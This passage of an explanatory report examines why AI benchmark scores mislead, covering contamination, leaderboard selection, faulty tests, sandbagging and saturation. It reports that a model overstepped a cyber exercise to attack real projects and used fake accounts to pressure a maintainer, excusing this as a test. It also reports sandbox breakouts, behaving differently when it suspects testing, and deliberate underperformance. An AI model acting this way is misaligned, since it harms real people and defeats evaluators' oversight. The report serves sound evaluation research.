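Researchers can estimate contamination directly by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and seeing which models do worse on it. Recht and colleagues did this with photographs. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reports accuracy drops of up to 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. The leading models' accuracy fell very little.

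This kind of evidence is more useful than proof that a model has seen a test. OpenAI showed that three models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. A model that remembers a question may have been able to answer it without having seen it before.

Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam, according to hugobowne. Another model then checked the records for answers that Mythos Preview had looked up and marked those questions wrong. These precautions work only for leaks that somebody knows about or the checking model notices.

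### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the results of these contests into ratings, much as chess federations do. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million contests between 243 models on Chatbot Arena. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the published rating by about 100 points.

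Luck accounts for some of this advantage. If ten versions were equally good and each rating had a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest-rated version would appear about 15 points better than it was. With 27 versions, it would appear about 20 points better. A gain of 100 points requires real differences in how much voters like the versions. Choosing the most popular version is ordinary product development if the company then sells that version, but Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed this, so the model on the leaderboard could differ from the one available to customers.

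The same companies also got more data to train on. Google's and OpenAI's models each received roughly a fifth of all visitors' requests, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. The models' win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture to 49.9% when it made up 70%. None of this involved the test questions themselves, so a search for leaked questions would have found nothing wrong.

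Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that its model appeared less often than rivals'. Their account of the site's motives therefore calls for some caution, though this conflict of interest does not affect the arithmetic. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A safety leaderboard would need the same rules, because a company could otherwise test thirty versions of its chatbot for honesty and report only the luckiest score.

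### Tests that reject correct answers

A score can also mislead when nobody has tried to game it. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real programming problem and runs automatic tests on the solution. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models had not solved them reliably, and judged 59.4% of the audited tasks faulty. Some tests required a detail that the task had not mentioned, such as a function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the task.

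That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original solutions might score only about 84%. Someone who remembered the original solution would know the function's name and pass, so faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. As models approached that level, further gains depended increasingly on what they had seen in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case to show that faults in a test can make scores level off while models are still improving.

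Auditing only the tasks that models fail is efficient, but it misses tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both such tests and faults that cause models to fail.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Evaluators have long worried that a model might behave well only because it knows it is being watched. An incident in July 2026 showed that the opposite mistake is dangerous too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The evaluators had left the internet connected, and the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and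 organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, it attacked no less often, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The errors in its reasoning were also one-sided, in that it never wrongly argued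 that a simulated target was real.

The model's mistakes were one-sided, whereas simply being bad at telling tests from reality should have led to mistakes in both directions. This suggests that its belief in a simulation was partly an excuse for finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the rates varied a lot. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

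Newer models behaved better in these tests, but nobody is sure why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. If q is the share of test scenarios that a model recognises as tests, the rate of bad behaviour that an evaluator sees is

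measured rate = q × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of the test scenarios as tests, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 5.6%, although the rate in real use would be closer to 20%.

Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to see whether models would break out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says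 this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For suspicion alone to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios, assuming it behaved exactly like Mythos 5 when unsuspecting and perfectly when suspicious. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same rate, 3.3%. Better training is therefore probably part of the explanation, although a model can recognise a test without saying so.

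In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) study four models, separately examining how readily each distinguishes tests from real use unprompted and whether it can do so when asked. A model that rarely mentions tests but can identify them when asked might still behave differently when tested.

### Doing badly on purpose

A developer or a model may have an incentive to score low on a hazardous-capability benchmark. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models could do so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user gave a password, and this behavior carried over to WMDP, the benchmark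 of hazardous knowledge.

These models underperformed because people told or trained them to, so the experiments do not show how often a model would do it on its own. They do show that a model with a low score on WMDP and a normal score on MMLU may never have learned the material, may have had it removed, or may be hiding it.

Regulation could give developers a reason to hide what their models can do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies that criticize benchmarks, notes that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company whose model scores lower on such a test may face fewer obligations. The usual checks for gaming would miss a deliberately low score because they look for scores that are too high.

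### Hidden and rotating questions

Hidden questions are a good defence against contamination and also a way to measure it. Phan and colleagues kept some of the exam's questions private, so anyone with access to both sets can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public ones. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.

Keeping questions hidden is harder when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. Anthropic keeps many customers' requests for 30 days to watch for misuse, and this safety measure made Claude Fable 5 harder for outsiders to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on the model because of this policy. The foundation said it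 would run the test if it could do so without handing over the questions.

Rotating the questions limits the damage from a leak, because a leaked set soon goes out of use. But rotation is expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam needed half a million dollars in prizes for one round. Rotation also does nothing to prevent sandbagging or test recognition, since a model can recognise the style of a safety test without having seen the question.

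### Collecting questions that fool the current model

Another idea is to make the test harder as models improve. On Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong, and other people check that the official answer is right. Researchers then train a better model using the successful questions and repeat the process. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that such tests stay useful for longer because there is no fixed set of questions to optimise for.

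But the process does not guarantee steady progress. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt studied a mathematical version that alternates between collecting the current model's errors and training a new model on everything collected so far. They proved that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. The guarantees are even weaker if labelers sometimes disagree. Feeding several rounds of this kind into another guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

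The theorem shows only that stalling can happen. It also concerns using Dynabench to produce better models rather than to rank them. For ranking, the main difficulty is fairness. Questions kept because they fooled one model reflect that model's weaknesses more than other models', so it may score lower than an equally good model that wasn't used to collect them. Humanity's Last Exam reduced this problem by trying its questions on several models, but it still favoured models unlike those.

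### Giving every model the same practice

Hardt and his co-authors Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner tested his idea of equal practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer language models had seemed to do much better than older ones that had used similar amounts of computation. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, most of that advantage disappeared. The newer models had apparently practiced more on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

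This remedy addresses advantages that searches for leaked questions miss, such as the benefit of training on Arena data. It requires access to the model's weights or a service that allows further training, so outsiders often cannot use it on the most capable models.

Extra training before a test can be very useful when evaluating hazardous capabilities. Evaluators of an open model want to know what somebody could get out of it, and an attacker could also train it further. If brief training greatly raises a model's score on dangerous material, the original low score was misleading, whether because of sandbagging, refusals or unfamiliarity with the format.

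### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to decide in advance when to revise, extend or retire a benchmark. In practice, a benchmark often stays in use until somebody discovers how badly it has decayed. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified only after the audit, and then also had to withdraw its recommendation of the replacement.

A retirement rule needs a precise measure. In the worked example, with scores of 90% and 88%, a builder who promised to retire the test at an index of 0.9 would already have retired it under the default setting but would keep it under the ordinary formula. It would be simpler to state the smallest difference that matters, such as two points, and retire the test when it can no longer detect differences of that size among the leading models. The rule should also cover faulty tasks, because if an audit finds that 16% of the tasks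 are broken, a two-point gap at the top may mean nothing even if it is statistically significant.

When models pass a warning test, that may be exactly what the test was meant to reveal. If its makers replace it with a harder one each time, the warning never leads to a decision. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk thresholds, which he thinks "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". The makers of a warning test should decide beforehand what a company or government will do when a model passes, as well as which test comes next.

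### What saturation costs

Saturation can be good news when a benchmark serves as a research target, because if the test was sound, researchers have solved the problem and can move on. If the test was flawed, they waste effort on differences that come from luck or quirks of the test, and reviewers may reject good ideas for not raising a score already near its maximum. The loss is limited because somebody can build a harder target, as Li and colleagues did with LAION-C.

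A safety score can also saturate at the bottom. In the sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 broke out in about 56 of 1,800 scenarios (3.1%) and Opus 5.5 in about 59 (3.3%). The difference is about a third of a standard error, too small to show which model is safer, but 56 breakouts still give researchers plenty to study.

Saturation does more harm to a test that people use to rule out danger. Once models pass it, evaluators have to run studies with experts or novices, which may take longer than the interval between models. AISI had expected to use its hardest cyber test for several months. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computation. The version that AISI tested lacked the safeguards that OpenAI added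 for the public release. Until AISI has a harder test, it can tell the government that such models have passed this level, but not how far beyond it they are.
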